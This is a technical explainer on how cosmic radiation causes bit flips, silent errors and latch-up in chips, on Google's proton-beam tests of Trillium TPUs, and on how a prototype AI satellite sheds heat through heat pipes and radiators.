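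This scheme fails when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, A passes while B and C fail, so the sum is again 6. The circuit would then flip the correct bit at position 6, leaving three wrong bits. Designers therefore add one more bit, which makes the number of ones in the whole word even. A single flip makes that total odd. If some checks fail but the total is still even, the hardware treats the error as a double flip and reports that it cannot repair it. Protecting a 64-bit word this way takes eight extra bits, or 12.5 percent more memory. Three flips, however, usually look like one and lead to a wrong repair.

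The error-correcting code works only if errors don't accumulate in the same word. The solar observatory SOHO, which orbits the Sun about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, reads through its 2-gigabit recorder every 29 minutes and corrects any flipped bits, a process called scrubbing. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO* (2015) gives a normal rate of 0.5 to 1.3 flips per minute. At one per minute, two independent flips should land in the same 16-bit word between scrubs only about once in 18 years. The risk rises quickly during a solar burst, because ten times as many flips make a double flip 100 times as likely.

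One particle can also flip several neighboring cells. Error-correcting codes have worked well when only one bit in a word flips (Xiong, 2024, *Evaluation of Multi-Cell Upsets at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology Node*). On SOHO, each memory chip holds only one bit of any word, so a hit on a single chip cannot flip two bits of the same word. Designers of other memories place the bits of a word far apart for a similar effect. Smaller cells make it harder to limit errors to one bit per word, because a cloud of charge of the same size covers more cells.

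### From a corrected bit to a short circuit

The effect of a particle depends on where it hits and which checks protect that part of the chip.

| Fault | What happens | What it takes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected bit | One bit in a word flips and the code repairs it | Nothing; the program continues |
| Uncorrectable memory error | The code detects two flipped bits but cannot repair them | Reloading the data, and often restarting the program |
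| Silent data corruption | A wrong value passes every check | Repeating or checking the calculation, if anyone suspects an error |
| Functional interrupt | A flip in a control circuit hangs or crashes the device | A restart |
| Latch-up | A particle triggers a short circuit between power and ground | Cutting the power before the chip burns out |

Silent data corruption often starts in the arithmetic circuits, which error-correcting codes for memory do not cover. If a particle disturbs a multiplication in a TPU and the chip stores the wrong result, the memory computes its check bits from that result, so every later read passes the check. Whether the error matters depends on the calculation, and many small errors in an AI model do not change its answer.

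Latch-up can happen because manufacturers build the two types of transistor side by side. The layers of silicon between them form two unintended transistors, each of which can switch the other on. Both are normally off, but if a particle turns one on, they keep each other on, and a large current flows until the power is cut. The layer of insulator in some hardened chips prevents this. Ordinary chips get some protection from their low voltage, since the pair usually needs about a volt or more to stay on and the core of a modern processor runs below that. The power regulators and the circuits that connect the chip to the board often run at higher voltages, so a TPU board could still suffer a latch-up even if the TPU's core is immune.

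### Do smaller transistors make it worse?

Shrinking a transistor lowers its critical charge, so a weaker hit can flip it, but also makes it a smaller target that collects less charge from each hit. For decades the smaller target mattered more. Chatterjee shows that errors per bit fell with each generation down to 7 nanometers, with an especially large drop when manufacturers adopted FinFETs. These transistors stand up from the silicon like fins, and only a narrow neck connects them to the material below, where most of the charge appears. Error rates for whole chips improved much less because designers used the space to add more bits. A 5-nanometer process fits about 3.5 times as many static memory cells into the same area as a 16-nanometer one.

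Chatterjee expected the error rate per bit to keep falling, but it rose at 5 nanometers. In *Soft Error Characterization of D-FFs at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology*, Xiong, Feeley and colleagues found that flip-flops, the circuits that hold a bit between clock ticks, had about twice the overall error rate of the 7-nanometer generation. The critical charge had fallen by more than the collected charge. However, they tested for conditions on the ground, and the increase depended on the particle: 148 percent for alpha particles, 168 percent for slow neutrons and 26 percent for fast neutrons. Fast neutrons are the best stand-in for the protons in orbit, because both cause errors by breaking nuclei. In low orbit, the increase at 5 nanometers may therefore have been closer to 26 percent than to 100 percent.

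The historical decline in errors per bit may have stopped only temporarily. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that it does not hold beyond 5 nanometers, but Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*, found that errors per bit in static memory fell again at 3 nanometers. They also found that the error rate at 3 nanometers rises exponentially as the supply voltage falls. This is a problem for a satellite, where power is scarce and lowering the voltage is one of the easiest ways to save it.

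*Evaluation of Fin Geometry and VT-Variant on Single-Event Effects* reports simulations of the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer generations in which changing the transistor's shape had little effect on the charge it collected, while the design of the circuit mattered a great deal. Two chips made with the same process can therefore have quite different error rates, and the only reliable way to find a TPU's error rate is to test one in a particle beam.

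## What happened when Google's TPUs were put in a proton beam?

Google irradiated Trillium TPUs and their host server with protons in a California laboratory and published the results about 11 months before the launch. One chip kept working after absorbing 20 times the dose that Google expects over five years in orbit. But the chips returned wrong results without warning about once for every 17 rad(Si) absorbed. At the dose rate Google expects in orbit, each chip would make about nine such errors a year, an estimate that is probably right to within a factor of about two. The test could not determine whether a heavy cosmic ray might destroy a chip.

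### The beam and the server

Google's engineers tested the TPU at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory at the University of California, Davis, using a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates protons along a widening spiral. It produced 67 MeV protons, well within the energy range of the protons trapped in the South Atlantic Anomaly. The engineers spread the beam over a circle 8 centimeters across, wide enough to cover the whole TPU package, including its high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

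The beam delivered between about 2 and 1,000 rad a minute. Google expects a shielded chip in orbit to absorb about 150 rad a year, so even the slowest setting delivered radiation some 7,000 times faster than the chip would receive it in space. A five-year dose takes just over six hours at that setting and 45 seconds at the fastest. The engineers needed a fast beam to find out how much radiation wears a chip out, and a slow one to count errors, because a chip that produces an error every 17 rad would produce one every second at 1,000 rad a minute.

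The team tested a standard TPU system with its heatsinks in place so the chips could run at full power. The main heatsink, on top, would have blocked the beam, so the protons came from below. They passed through about a millimeter of aluminum chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board before reaching the silicon. The team reshaped the smaller heatsink so the chip received an even dose, and used film that darkens under radiation to confirm that most of the protons got through.

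The chips ran three kinds of software in the beam. Memory tests wrote patterns into the HBM, read them back, and continued after logging any errors. Arithmetic tests kept the multiplying circuits busy but barely used the HBM. The third kind ran a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, from input to output. The arithmetic and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error, so each run gave one measurement of the dose a chip could absorb before it failed.

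Google describes these as the first published radiation results for a high-performance AI accelerator. *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, from the British neutron source ISIS, describes a beam test of Google's Coral TPU, but Coral is a much smaller, low-power chip.

### How much dose the chips withstood

The HBM was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. Its stress tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, which is 2.7 times the 750 rad that Google expects over five years. The arithmetic and transformer tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the experiment, which a chip would take a century to absorb at the expected 150 rad a year.

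A transformer normally keeps its weights in HBM, so the irregularities at 2 krad were evidently too mild to disrupt ordinary work. The stress tests may have detected memory cells that had begun to leak charge slightly faster than normal. Google has not described the irregularities in detail or said whether they faded after the beam was turned off.

Beals called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard". That fairly describes their tolerance for dose, although the thin insulators in modern transistors make it less surprising than it sounds. The test may even have been harsher than space in this respect, because it left the chips little time to recover. Google aimed the beam at the TPU package, so the test gives little information about the board's voltage regulators.

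Only one chip received 15 krad, and Google has not said how many it tested. Chips vary, and memory from another manufacturer could start to malfunction at a different dose. Spacecraft engineers commonly ask for parts that tolerate twice the expected dose, partly to cover such variation. The HBM slightly exceeds that standard, if the expected dose is right.

### Where the 150 rad a year comes from

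Google estimated the annual dose using standard radiation models for a sun-synchronous low orbit, although *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a dose that Google "observed". The beam test measured how the chips respond to dose, not how much they would receive in space.

The 10 millimeters of aluminum shielding in Google's estimate is a lot for a small satellite. *Small Magnetic Sensors for Space Applications* gives a reference dose of 10 krad for three years in a 700-kilometer polar orbit behind the more typical 1 millimeter. That is about 3,300 rad a year, or 22 times Google's estimate. At that rate, the HBM would reach 2 krad in about seven months.

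Google's margin on radiation dose therefore applies to a well-shielded chip. Heatsinks, structural panels and batteries also stop particles, so the shield does not have to be a solid aluminum box. But these parts protect the chip only in the directions they cover, so an engineer has to add up the material along every line of sight from the chip to space.

### How often particles caused errors

Google reports each kind of fault as the average dose between events. Specialists usually convert this to a cross-section, the chip's effective target area for the fault. The conversion requires knowing how many protons deliver one rad.

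One rad is 62.4 million MeV of energy absorbed per gram of silicon. A 67 MeV proton loses about 7.9 MeV for each gram per square centimeter of silicon that it crosses. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 7.9 million protons per square centimeter for each rad. (The two 7.9s are a coincidence.) If a fault occurs once every D rad, its cross-section is

σ = 1 / (7.9 × 10⁶ × D) = 1.27 × 10⁻⁷ / D cm²

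For one silent error every 17 rad, this gives an area of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ square centimeters, or 0.75 square micrometers. The whole chip behaves as if protons could cause a silent error only by hitting a single spot less than a micrometer wide.

The table applies the same formula to all the faults. Its last column multiplies Google's 150 rad a year by the number of events per rad.

| Fault | Average dose per event | Cross-section (cm²) | Expected events per year in orbit |
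|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in a TPU | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 to 10.4 |
| Uncorrectable error in a TPU's HBM | 44 rad | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 |
| Crash of a TPU | 5,000 rad | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.03 |
| Host crash from a hit on its processor | 450 rad | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.33 |
| Host crash from a hit on its memory | 400 rad | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.38 |

The host is much more likely to crash than a TPU. If the processor and memory rates add, a host would crash about once every 17 months, and a TPU about once every 33 years. For keeping such a computer running in orbit, the ordinary server parts are probably a bigger concern than the AI chip.

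Silent errors are the most frequent fault in the table. Google attributes them to the arithmetic circuits and the fast memory (SRAM) on the processing chip, because wrong data appeared when the HBM had reported no uncorrectable error. A burst of flipped bits could also get past the HBM's error-correcting code unreported, but such bursts should be rarer than the double flips that the code detects. Silent errors were more than twice as common as reported HBM errors, so Google's explanation is more likely.

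The figure for HBM errors is based on 203 events, so its statistical uncertainty is only about 7 percent. The TPU crash rate is much less certain. At one crash per 5 krad, even the chip that absorbed 15 krad would have crashed only about three times, so the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high.

At one error per 44 rad, the 203 HBM errors imply nearly 9 krad of exposure, more than four times the dose at which the memory began to show irregularities. The engineers may have spread this exposure over several chips. If they didn't, some of the errors came from memory that was already wearing out, and fresh memory would average fewer than one error per 44 rad.

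### The corrected errors that nobody counted

Google could not count the HBM errors that the memory corrected by itself. The memory's built-in software reports corrected errors only above a threshold that the manufacturer sets and customers cannot change. The number of corrected errors would have shown how sensitive the memory cells are and how heavily the memory relied on error correction.

It would also have helped explain the uncorrectable errors. One particle can flip two bits in the same word, or two particles can each flip one before the memory repairs the first. Single-particle errors happen equally often per rad at any beam intensity, but doubling the intensity makes two-particle errors occur four times as fast. In orbit, where particles arrive thousands of times less often, two-particle errors would almost never occur.

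A rough calculation suggests that single particles caused most of these errors. Trillium's 32 gigabytes of HBM hold about 4 billion words of 64 bits. If flips land at random, about 90,000 of them have to accumulate before two are likely to share a word. The beam would have had to flip about 2,000 bits per rad to produce an uncorrectable error every 44 rad this way, and modern memory is usually far less sensitive than that. The speed of the test therefore probably had little effect on the estimate of 3.4 uncorrectable errors a year. Google could check this by comparing the error rates at two beam intensities.

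### From the beam to orbit

Google estimates the error rate in orbit by dividing the expected dose of 150 rad a year by the 17 rad between silent errors, which gives 8.8 errors per chip per year. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so a chip that completes one inference (one run of the model on an input) every second would make one silent error in about 3.6 million inferences. Google rounds this to "on the order of 1 per 3 million" and considers it probably acceptable for inference.

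The hours of operation matter more than the number of inferences. If each inference took ten seconds instead of one, the chance of an error in any one of them would be ten times as high, but the chip would still make about nine errors a year. Google also assumes that each error spoils only one inference, which may be too optimistic. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of another AI accelerator, which in one event gave the same kind of wrong answer for 39 inputs in a row. Google's transformer test stopped at the first significant error, so it could not show how long a fault would have lasted.

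The rate of 17 rad per error is somewhat uncertain because the beam slowed before it reached the chip. The figure of 7.9 million protons per rad applies to protons that arrive at 67 MeV, but Google's protons had already lost energy in the metal and the board. If the metal and the board used up half of the protons' range, the protons would have reached the chip with about 45 MeV. Each would then have deposited about a third more energy in the chip, so one rad would have taken only 5.8 million protons.

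If Google measured the dose at the chip, the figure of 17 rad per error is correct and the cross-section should be about a third larger. If Google calculated the dose from the beam before it entered the server, the cross-section is correct but the chip absorbed about 23 rad per error. The estimate for orbit would then fall from 8.8 errors a year to 6.5, and the chips would have survived about a third more dose than Google reported.

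### Why a rad in orbit differs from a rad in the beam

A more serious difficulty is that equal doses from different particles don't cause equal numbers of errors. Guertin (2017) reports in *Board Level Proton Testing Book of Knowledge*, a review for NASA, that 10 billion protons per square centimeter deliver about 2,000 rad at 50 MeV but only about 600 rad at 200 MeV. One rad therefore takes about 5 million protons per square centimeter at 50 MeV, or 17 million at 200 MeV. Most errors caused by protons come from collisions with nuclei, and the chance of a collision changes much less with energy than the dose per proton does. A rad of 200 MeV protons should therefore cause roughly three times as many errors as a rad of 50 MeV protons, and about twice as many as a rad from Google's beam.

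Behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, a chip in orbit is hit by protons of many energies. Those above 100 MeV cause more errors per rad than Google's beam did. Others have nearly stopped when they reach the chip, and they cause fewer errors per rad because they deposit a lot of energy but break few nuclei. The two effects partly cancel, but how much depends on the orbit and the shield.

Google's simple method of converting dose to errors would greatly overestimate the errors behind a thin shield. Behind 1 millimeter of aluminum, where the dose is 3,300 rad a year, it would predict nearly 200 silent errors per chip. Most of the extra dose comes from electrons and slow protons, which cause few errors, so the real error rate would be somewhat higher than behind the thick shield, but far less than 22 times as high.

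Specialists avoid this problem by leaving dose out of the calculation. They measure the cross-section at several proton energies and fit a curve through the results. They then multiply the cross-section at each energy by the number of protons of that energy in the orbit and add up the products. For heavy ions they do the same with linear energy transfer (LET) in place of energy:

rate = ∫ σ(L) × φ(L) dL

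Here φ(L) is the number of particles with an LET of L that cross each square centimeter per day. The curve for σ(L) usually has the form

σ(L) = σ_max × (1 − exp(−((L − L₀)/W)^s))

Particles below the threshold L₀ have no effect. Above it, the cross-section rises toward a maximum, σ_max, at a rate set by W and s. *Research on a General SER Rate Prediction Model* gives a worked example for a 28-nanometer memory chip. Fluorine ions with an LET of about 4 caused no errors, chlorine ions at 13 did, and bismuth ions at 100 gave a cross-section about eight times that of chlorine. Combining the fitted curve with the spectrum of cosmic rays behind 3 millimeters of aluminum gives the error rate in space.

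This method isn't precise either. In an example from Guertin's review, full data on latch-up in an old signal processor gave an estimated rate of one event every 65 days, but changing the assumed shape of the sensitive region raised that rate almost fivefold. Google has data from only one beam energy and none from heavy ions, so it cannot draw either curve for Trillium.

Guertin's rule of thumb gives a rough check. A device that shows N events when exposed to 10 billion protons per square centimeter at 200 MeV should have one event every 2,000/N days in the International Space Station's orbit. A chip that has one silent error every 17 rad in Google's beam would have about 75 during that exposure, assuming it responds to each 200 MeV proton as it did to each 67 MeV one. In the station's orbit, it would then have one silent error every 27 days, or about 14 a year.

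That is about 1.5 times Google's estimate, which is good agreement for two crude methods. The Space Station flies lower than Google's satellites would and avoids the highest latitudes, so the rule doesn't apply exactly. Given these uncertainties, a well-shielded Trillium chip running continuously would probably make 5 to 20 silent errors a year.

### Can protons stand in for heavy ions?

Neither estimate says much about the rarer, heavier cosmic rays, and specialists have argued for decades about whether a proton test can cover them.

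Testing a whole board with protons can be much cheaper than the traditional approach, which uses separate heavy-ion tests for each type of component. A NASA handbook for the Space Shuttle's electronics originally relied on such tests, but from 1995 high-energy beams made it practical to irradiate larger assemblies. Guertin's *Lessons and Recommendations for Board-Level Testing with Protons* puts the cost of the traditional approach at $500,000 to $1 million for a single flight board. A proton test of a ready-made board can cost a few thousand dollars, because fast protons pass through packages, boards and metal that would stop ordinary ion beams.

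Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center developed the method for Space Station equipment, then modeled the effects of heavier ions from proton data alone. According to NASA Tech Briefs, they concluded that the error rate from heavy ions was a fraction of the proton rate, and that the fraction depended on altitude. The argument relies on the recoiling nuclei that protons produce inside a chip, which are also heavy ions. If a fault occurs often under protons, the recoils have probably produced most of the conditions that trigger it in low orbit.

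Guertin finds that a proton test gives a very good estimate of a fault's rate in orbit if the fault occurs many times during the test, even though he calls protons "terrible stand-ins for heavy ions". Silent errors and HBM errors both occurred many times in Google's test. However, his evidence is mainly for the Space Station's orbit, where Earth's magnetic field cuts the number of cosmic rays by about a factor of four. The field gives less protection in a near-polar orbit, so heavy ions would add more errors there than the proton data suggest.

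The serious disagreement is about faults that the proton test doesn't trigger. NASA (2016) described proton-only testing of boards as "of … limited value" in a presentation that included an iPad irradiated at UC Davis, where Google ran its test. Ladbury and Lauenstein (2016) explain one reason in *Evaluating Constraints on Heavy-Ion SEE Susceptibility Imposed by Proton SEE Testing*. Only about one 200 MeV proton in 290,000 produces a recoil ion, so even after a long exposure, these ions leave much of a modern chip untouched. They calculate that an Intel i7 processor receives about one recoil ion for every 8,000 transistors in the standard exposure of 10 billion protons per square centimeter.

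Google's most heavily irradiated chip did better in this respect. Its dose of 15 krad corresponds to about 120 billion protons per square centimeter, or 12 times the standard exposure. If the same proportion of protons produced recoils, there was about one recoil for every 240 square micrometers, an area that holds some 24,000 transistors on a chip as dense as Nvidia's H100. An ordinary heavy-ion test uses about 10 million ions per square centimeter, some 25 times the number of these recoils, and the experimenters know the LET of each beam.

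### Why latch-up remains an open question

Latch-up is the hardest fault to rule out with protons, because the short circuit can draw in charge from 10 micrometers or more below the surface. A heavy cosmic ray leaves charge along this whole depth, but the recoil ions that protons produce start inside the chip with limited energy and soon stop.

The limit exists because a proton can transfer at most about 13 percent of its energy to a silicon nucleus, even in a head-on collision. That is 26.6 MeV for a 200 MeV proton and 8.9 MeV for one of Google's 67 MeV protons. Even if all 8.9 MeV went into a layer 10 micrometers deep, the effect would equal that of a cosmic ray with an LET of about 4 MeV·cm²/mg. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays can reach nearly 30. A circuit that latches up only above an LET of 10, for example, could pass Google's test every time and still fail in orbit.

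Ladbury and Lauenstein tested how much a clean proton result can prove about a device's response to heavy ions. They took 175 plausible response curves and checked which ones a proton test could usefully limit. For a sensitive region 10 micrometers deep, the standard exposure at 200 MeV set no useful limit on 122 of the curves. Raising the exposure 30-fold still left about 41 percent of them without a useful limit.

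Guertin's counterexample is the HM65162, a small memory chip from 1985. Its proton cross-section for latch-up is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimeters, so the standard exposure should produce 1.4 latch-ups on average. About one test in four would produce none by chance, so an engineer could approve a part that latches up every 100 days in orbit. For this reason, Guertin allows for as many as 0.01 damaging events a day on a board that passes the standard test. For a board tested at ten times the exposure, he lowers the figure only to 0.003.

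Google reported no latch-up, and one of its chips received slightly more than the larger of these exposures. Taken at face value, Guertin's figure would still allow one destructive event every 11 months, or more than five during a five-year mission. That rate is an upper limit based on the worst components known. The TPU is probably far safer because its core runs at a low voltage, but the proton test provides little evidence that it is safer.

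Google's setup also departed from Guertin's advice. He recommends protons of at least 190 MeV, both to produce stronger recoils and to reduce the dose that comes with them. He advises against sending the beam through heatsinks and suggests cooling with fans instead, though fans may not be practical for a TPU at full power. He also recommends giving no unit more than 2 krad, so that testers don't mistake wear from dose for the effect of a single particle. Google's HBM began to show irregularities at that same dose. Google exceeded it to find out how much dose the chips could take, but a single-event test would ideally use fresh chips.

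The rest of the board received less attention, though a TPU that survives is of little use if the voltage regulator that powers it latches up and burns out. Guertin describes board tests with a beam covering about a tenth of a square meter, 20 times the area of Google's 8-centimeter circle. In the test by Memon and colleagues, all nine faults began under a wide beam covering the chip, its memory and other circuits on the board, and none under a narrower beam centered on the chip.

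### Why Google has not simply used heavy ions

A heavy-ion test would check for latch-up more directly, but it is difficult to do on a TPU. Ordinary heavy-ion test beams stop within a fraction of a millimeter of material, so engineers have to remove the heatsink and open or thin the package to expose the silicon. The chip then has to run without its normal cooling. HBM is even harder to test because the upper memory layers in each stack shield the lower ones. Ladbury and Lauenstein acknowledge that proton tests, despite their weaknesses, may be the only option for many complex, highly integrated components. Small-satellite builders still rely on them. *Evaluation by Proton-Radiation Tests of a COTS-Embedded Computer*, for example, describes a test of a commercial computer running flight software.

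Beam time is also scarce. *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation* (2026) proposes adapting accelerators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to provide about 1,900 more hours of heavy-ion testing a year. That is an increase of about 50 percent, which implies that Europe now has fewer than 4,000 hours a year. The ions would have up to 100 MeV for each proton and neutron in the nucleus, enough for iron to penetrate a few millimeters of silicon. At that energy, Google could irradiate a TPU with much less dismantling and test whether heavy ions make it latch up.

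## How are the chips cooled in a vacuum?

The TPUs cannot run at full power without heatsinks, so Google left the heatsinks attached during its radiation test. In orbit, no air flows past a heatsink's fins, and a satellite can shed heat continuously only as infrared radiation. The heat therefore has to reach an outside surface large enough to radiate it away, and the prototype uses heat pipes and radiators for this. Even so, only one of its four TPUs can run at a time, for 15 to 20 minutes, and heat probably limits the length of each run.

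### Why fans and pumps do not finish the job

In a data center, fans or water pipes carry heat away from the chips, and the building releases it into the outside air, often by evaporating water. A satellite has no surrounding air to release heat into. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that using more power for computing means "dumping more heat into the confined environment inside of the satellite".

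Fans and pumps can move heat around inside a spacecraft, but the heat still has to leave it. A fan in a sealed, air-filled box would carry heat from the chips to the walls. The International Space Station pumps liquid ammonia through cooling loops to large radiator panels, which release the heat into space.

The only alternative to radiating heat is to release material that carries the heat away. Spacesuits do this by letting water escape as vapor, which is practical for a spacewalk of a few hours. A satellite removing 1 kilowatt of heat this way would use about 35 kilograms of water a day.

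### From the chip to the radiator

Suppose a TPU draws 300 watts and has 8 square centimeters of silicon. (These figures are illustrative, not Google's.) Each square centimeter of the chip then produces about 37 watts, while a square centimeter of radiator at 57°C sheds only 0.06 watts, so the heat has to spread over an area about 600 times as large as the chip.

Heat first has to get out of the chip's package and into a metal plate. Two metal surfaces that look flat touch only at their high spots. On Earth, air in the gaps conducts some heat, but in orbit the gaps are empty. A chip of this size separated from the plate by a vacuum would lose less than one watt. Engineers therefore fill the gap with a thermal interface material, such as a soft pad, a paste or a thin sheet of metal. With a layer 0.05 millimeters thick that conducts heat as well as a good paste, the chip would be about 4 degrees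 hotter than the plate. If bubbles or cracks took up half the layer's area, the difference would double.

A thermal paste that works in a data center may not suit a satellite. Some pastes release vapors in a vacuum, which can settle on lenses or solar cells. Repeated heating and cooling can also squeeze paste out from under the chip, and no technician can apply more in orbit.

Solid metal is a poor way to carry the heat any further. An aluminum bar half a meter long would need to weigh about 120 kilograms to carry 300 watts with a temperature drop of 10 degrees. A heat pipe can carry the same heat at a small fraction of that weight.

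### How a heat pipe works in weightlessness

A heat pipe is a sealed metal tube that contains a small amount of liquid and its vapor. Fine grooves or a porous lining, called a wick, cover the inside wall. At the end near the chip, heat evaporates liquid from the wick. The pressure there rises slightly and pushes the vapor toward the cooler end, where it condenses and releases its heat to the radiator. The wick then draws the liquid back without a pump, much as a paper towel soaks up a spill.

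Evaporation absorbs so much heat that very little fluid has to move. One gram of ammonia, a common choice for satellites, absorbs about 1,000 joules as it evaporates at 57°C, so removing 300 watts of heat requires a flow of about 0.3 grams per second. The ammonia evaporates and condenses at almost the same temperature, so the two ends of the pipe usually differ by only a few degrees.

Surface tension pulls the liquid through the wick with a pressure of

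ΔP = 2γ / r

Here γ is the liquid's surface tension and r is the radius of the pores. For ammonia at 57°C and pores half a millimeter in radius, the pressure is about 54 pascals. On Earth, that would lift the ammonia only 1 centimeter. In orbit the liquid is weightless, so the pressure only has to overcome friction and the pipe works in any direction. Smaller pores create more pressure but also resist the flow more.

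If the chip evaporates liquid faster than the wick can return it, the hot end of the heat pipe dries out and its temperature climbs quickly. So a designer has to size the pipes for the highest power the chips will draw, even if they draw it only briefly.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive heat transport such as this because it is more reliable. Pumped systems can break down. When one of the Space Station's ammonia pumps failed in 2010, astronauts had to go outside to replace it.

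### How large a radiator has to be

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect emitter, for which ε is 1. At 330 kelvins, or 57°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter radiates about 600 watts. A 1-kilowatt radiator would need about 1.65 square meters if it absorbed no heat from its surroundings.

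A radiator in orbit can also absorb heat from the Earth, which emits about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, a radiator facing the ground would absorb roughly 180 watts per square meter. The table gives illustrative areas for a one-sided radiator with an emissivity of 0.9.

| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter | Area for 1 kW, facing deep space | Area for 1 kW, facing Earth at night |
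|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W | 2.4 m² | 4.3 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 W | 1.65 m² | 2.4 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 766 W | 1.3 m² | 1.7 m² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 956 W | 1.05 m² | 1.3 m² |

A hotter radiator can be much smaller, but the chip is always hotter than the radiator, perhaps by 20 degrees or more, because each layer between them adds to the temperature difference. With the radiator at 370 kelvins, the chip would be close to or above the limit for most server hardware. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues plan to run their TPUs at normal temperatures, which probably rules out the last row.

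Sunlight is a bigger problem than the Earth's heat because a radiator's coating reflects less sunlight as it ages. A fresh white coating might absorb 15 percent of the sunlight that hits it, or about 200 watts per square meter in full sun. Years of ultraviolet light could double that. A radiator at 330 kelvins would then shed a net of only about 200 watts per square meter, so it would need 5 square meters to shed 1 kilowatt.

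A dawn-dusk orbit makes it easier to keep sunlight off the radiators. The Sun stays on roughly the same side of the satellite, so the radiators can stay permanently edge-on to it or in the shade of the solar panels. In the mid-morning orbit that the prototype probably flies, the Sun's direction relative to an Earth-pointing satellite changes throughout each circuit, so the satellite has to turn or let some sunlight reach its radiators.

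Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes a German research team that uses very short laser pulses to texture metal so that it emits more infrared. This could help bare metal a lot, since polished aluminum has an emissivity of only about 0.05. But emissivity can't exceed 1, so a radiator already at 0.9 could gain at most 11 percent.

Satellites in a cluster could also block each other's heat radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise this concern about formations denser than their 81-satellite example. In the example itself, the effect should be negligible, because a neighbor 100 meters away with 10 square meters of surface would block only about 0.03 percent of a radiator's output.

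### What Google built and tested

Before the launch, Google called cooling the chips "a crucial research challenge" in a post by Beals. According to NPR, the project is working with a combination of pipes and radiators, and Beals said the radiators are among the heaviest components on the current mission. Their weight adds to the cost of launch, and the team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips.

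At 5 to 10 kilograms per square meter, a plausible range for a panel with built-in heat pipes, a 1-kilowatt radiator at 330 kelvins would weigh about 8 to 17 kilograms. It also needs a clear view of space, so its placement has to be planned along with the solar panels and antennas. Cefalo (2026), in *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor*, complains that in almost every spacecraft program, somebody "finally" asks where the heat is supposed to go. Google seems to have considered this early, since its 2025 paper already named heat pipes and radiators.

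Google also tested the satellite in a thermal vacuum chamber, as a photograph published by NPR shows. In these tests, engineers pump out the air and cool the chamber's walls, often with liquid nitrogen, so that the walls absorb heat much as deep space would. Heaters or lamps simulate the heat from the Sun and the Earth. The engineers usually cycle the hardware between hot and cold several times and switch it on at both extremes. They may also hold the conditions steady until the temperatures stop changing, then compare those temperatures with the ones their computer model of the satellite predicted.

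NPR doesn't give the temperatures or length of Google's test. It also doesn't say whether a TPU ran at full power until its temperature leveled off, which would be the most useful detail. If it did, Google knew before launch how much heat the radiators could remove. A test run only in bursts would mainly have checked that the satellite could survive its planned schedule.

Gravity also complicates the test. If the chip's end of a heat pipe is a few centimeters above the radiator's end, the wick may fail to lift the liquid back and the pipe can stop working. If the chip's end is lower, gravity helps the liquid return and the pipe works better than it would in orbit. Engineers try to keep heat pipes level in the chamber, but they can't level all of them at once when a satellite's pipes run in several directions.

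### Why one chip runs for only minutes

The satellite can run a TPU for a while even if its radiators cannot keep up, because its metal absorbs heat. As an illustration, a 300-watt chip produces 360 kilojoules in 20 minutes, which would warm 20 kilograms of aluminum by 20 degrees if no heat escaped. The host computer would add more heat, but a run of this length is still reasonable for a small satellite. A second TPU would warm the metal about twice as fast.

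Spreading the chip's heat over the whole orbit allows a much smaller radiator. If the chip ran for 20 minutes of each 95-minute orbit, its average output would be 63 watts, which a radiator of 0.15 square meters could shed at 300 kelvins. A chip that ran all the time would need 0.73 square meters.

A large radiator would also keep losing heat between runs, because it can't be switched off. Half a square meter at 300 kelvins radiates about 200 watts whether or not the TPUs are on. With the chips idle most of the day, the satellite might need to spend scarce power on heaters to stay warm. Short runs and a modest radiator are a sensible compromise for a first test.

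Published accounts disagree about whether heat or power limits the runs. A week before the launch, Haslam's *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs* (2026) reported that heat limits them to 15 minutes, which matches NPR's account. Stanciuc repeated TechCrunch's explanation that power limits them to 20 minutes. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), also gives 20 minutes but attributes the limit to heat.

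Most likely, power limits how many chips can run and heat limits for how long. Four chips at 300 watts each would draw 1,200 watts, more than the satellite generates. Even two might be too many in a mid-morning orbit, where the panels are lit only about 65 percent of the time and would average at most 650 watts. One TPU, plus perhaps 200 watts for the host and 100 for the rest of the satellite, would bring the total to 600 watts. That just fits, so power alone would not force the chip to stop after 20 minutes. But if the hardware draws much more, the battery would also limit the length of a run.

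Google could show whether heat or stored energy limits the length of a run by publishing temperatures and battery levels from a few runs. Starting with a cold satellite could allow a longer run if heat is the limit, while running in full sunlight could do so if the limit is stored energy.

The difference between 15 and 20 minutes may only be rounding. But both reports of 15 minutes came before the TPUs ran in orbit, and both reports of 20 came after, so Google may have lengthened the runs after seeing how warm the satellite got.

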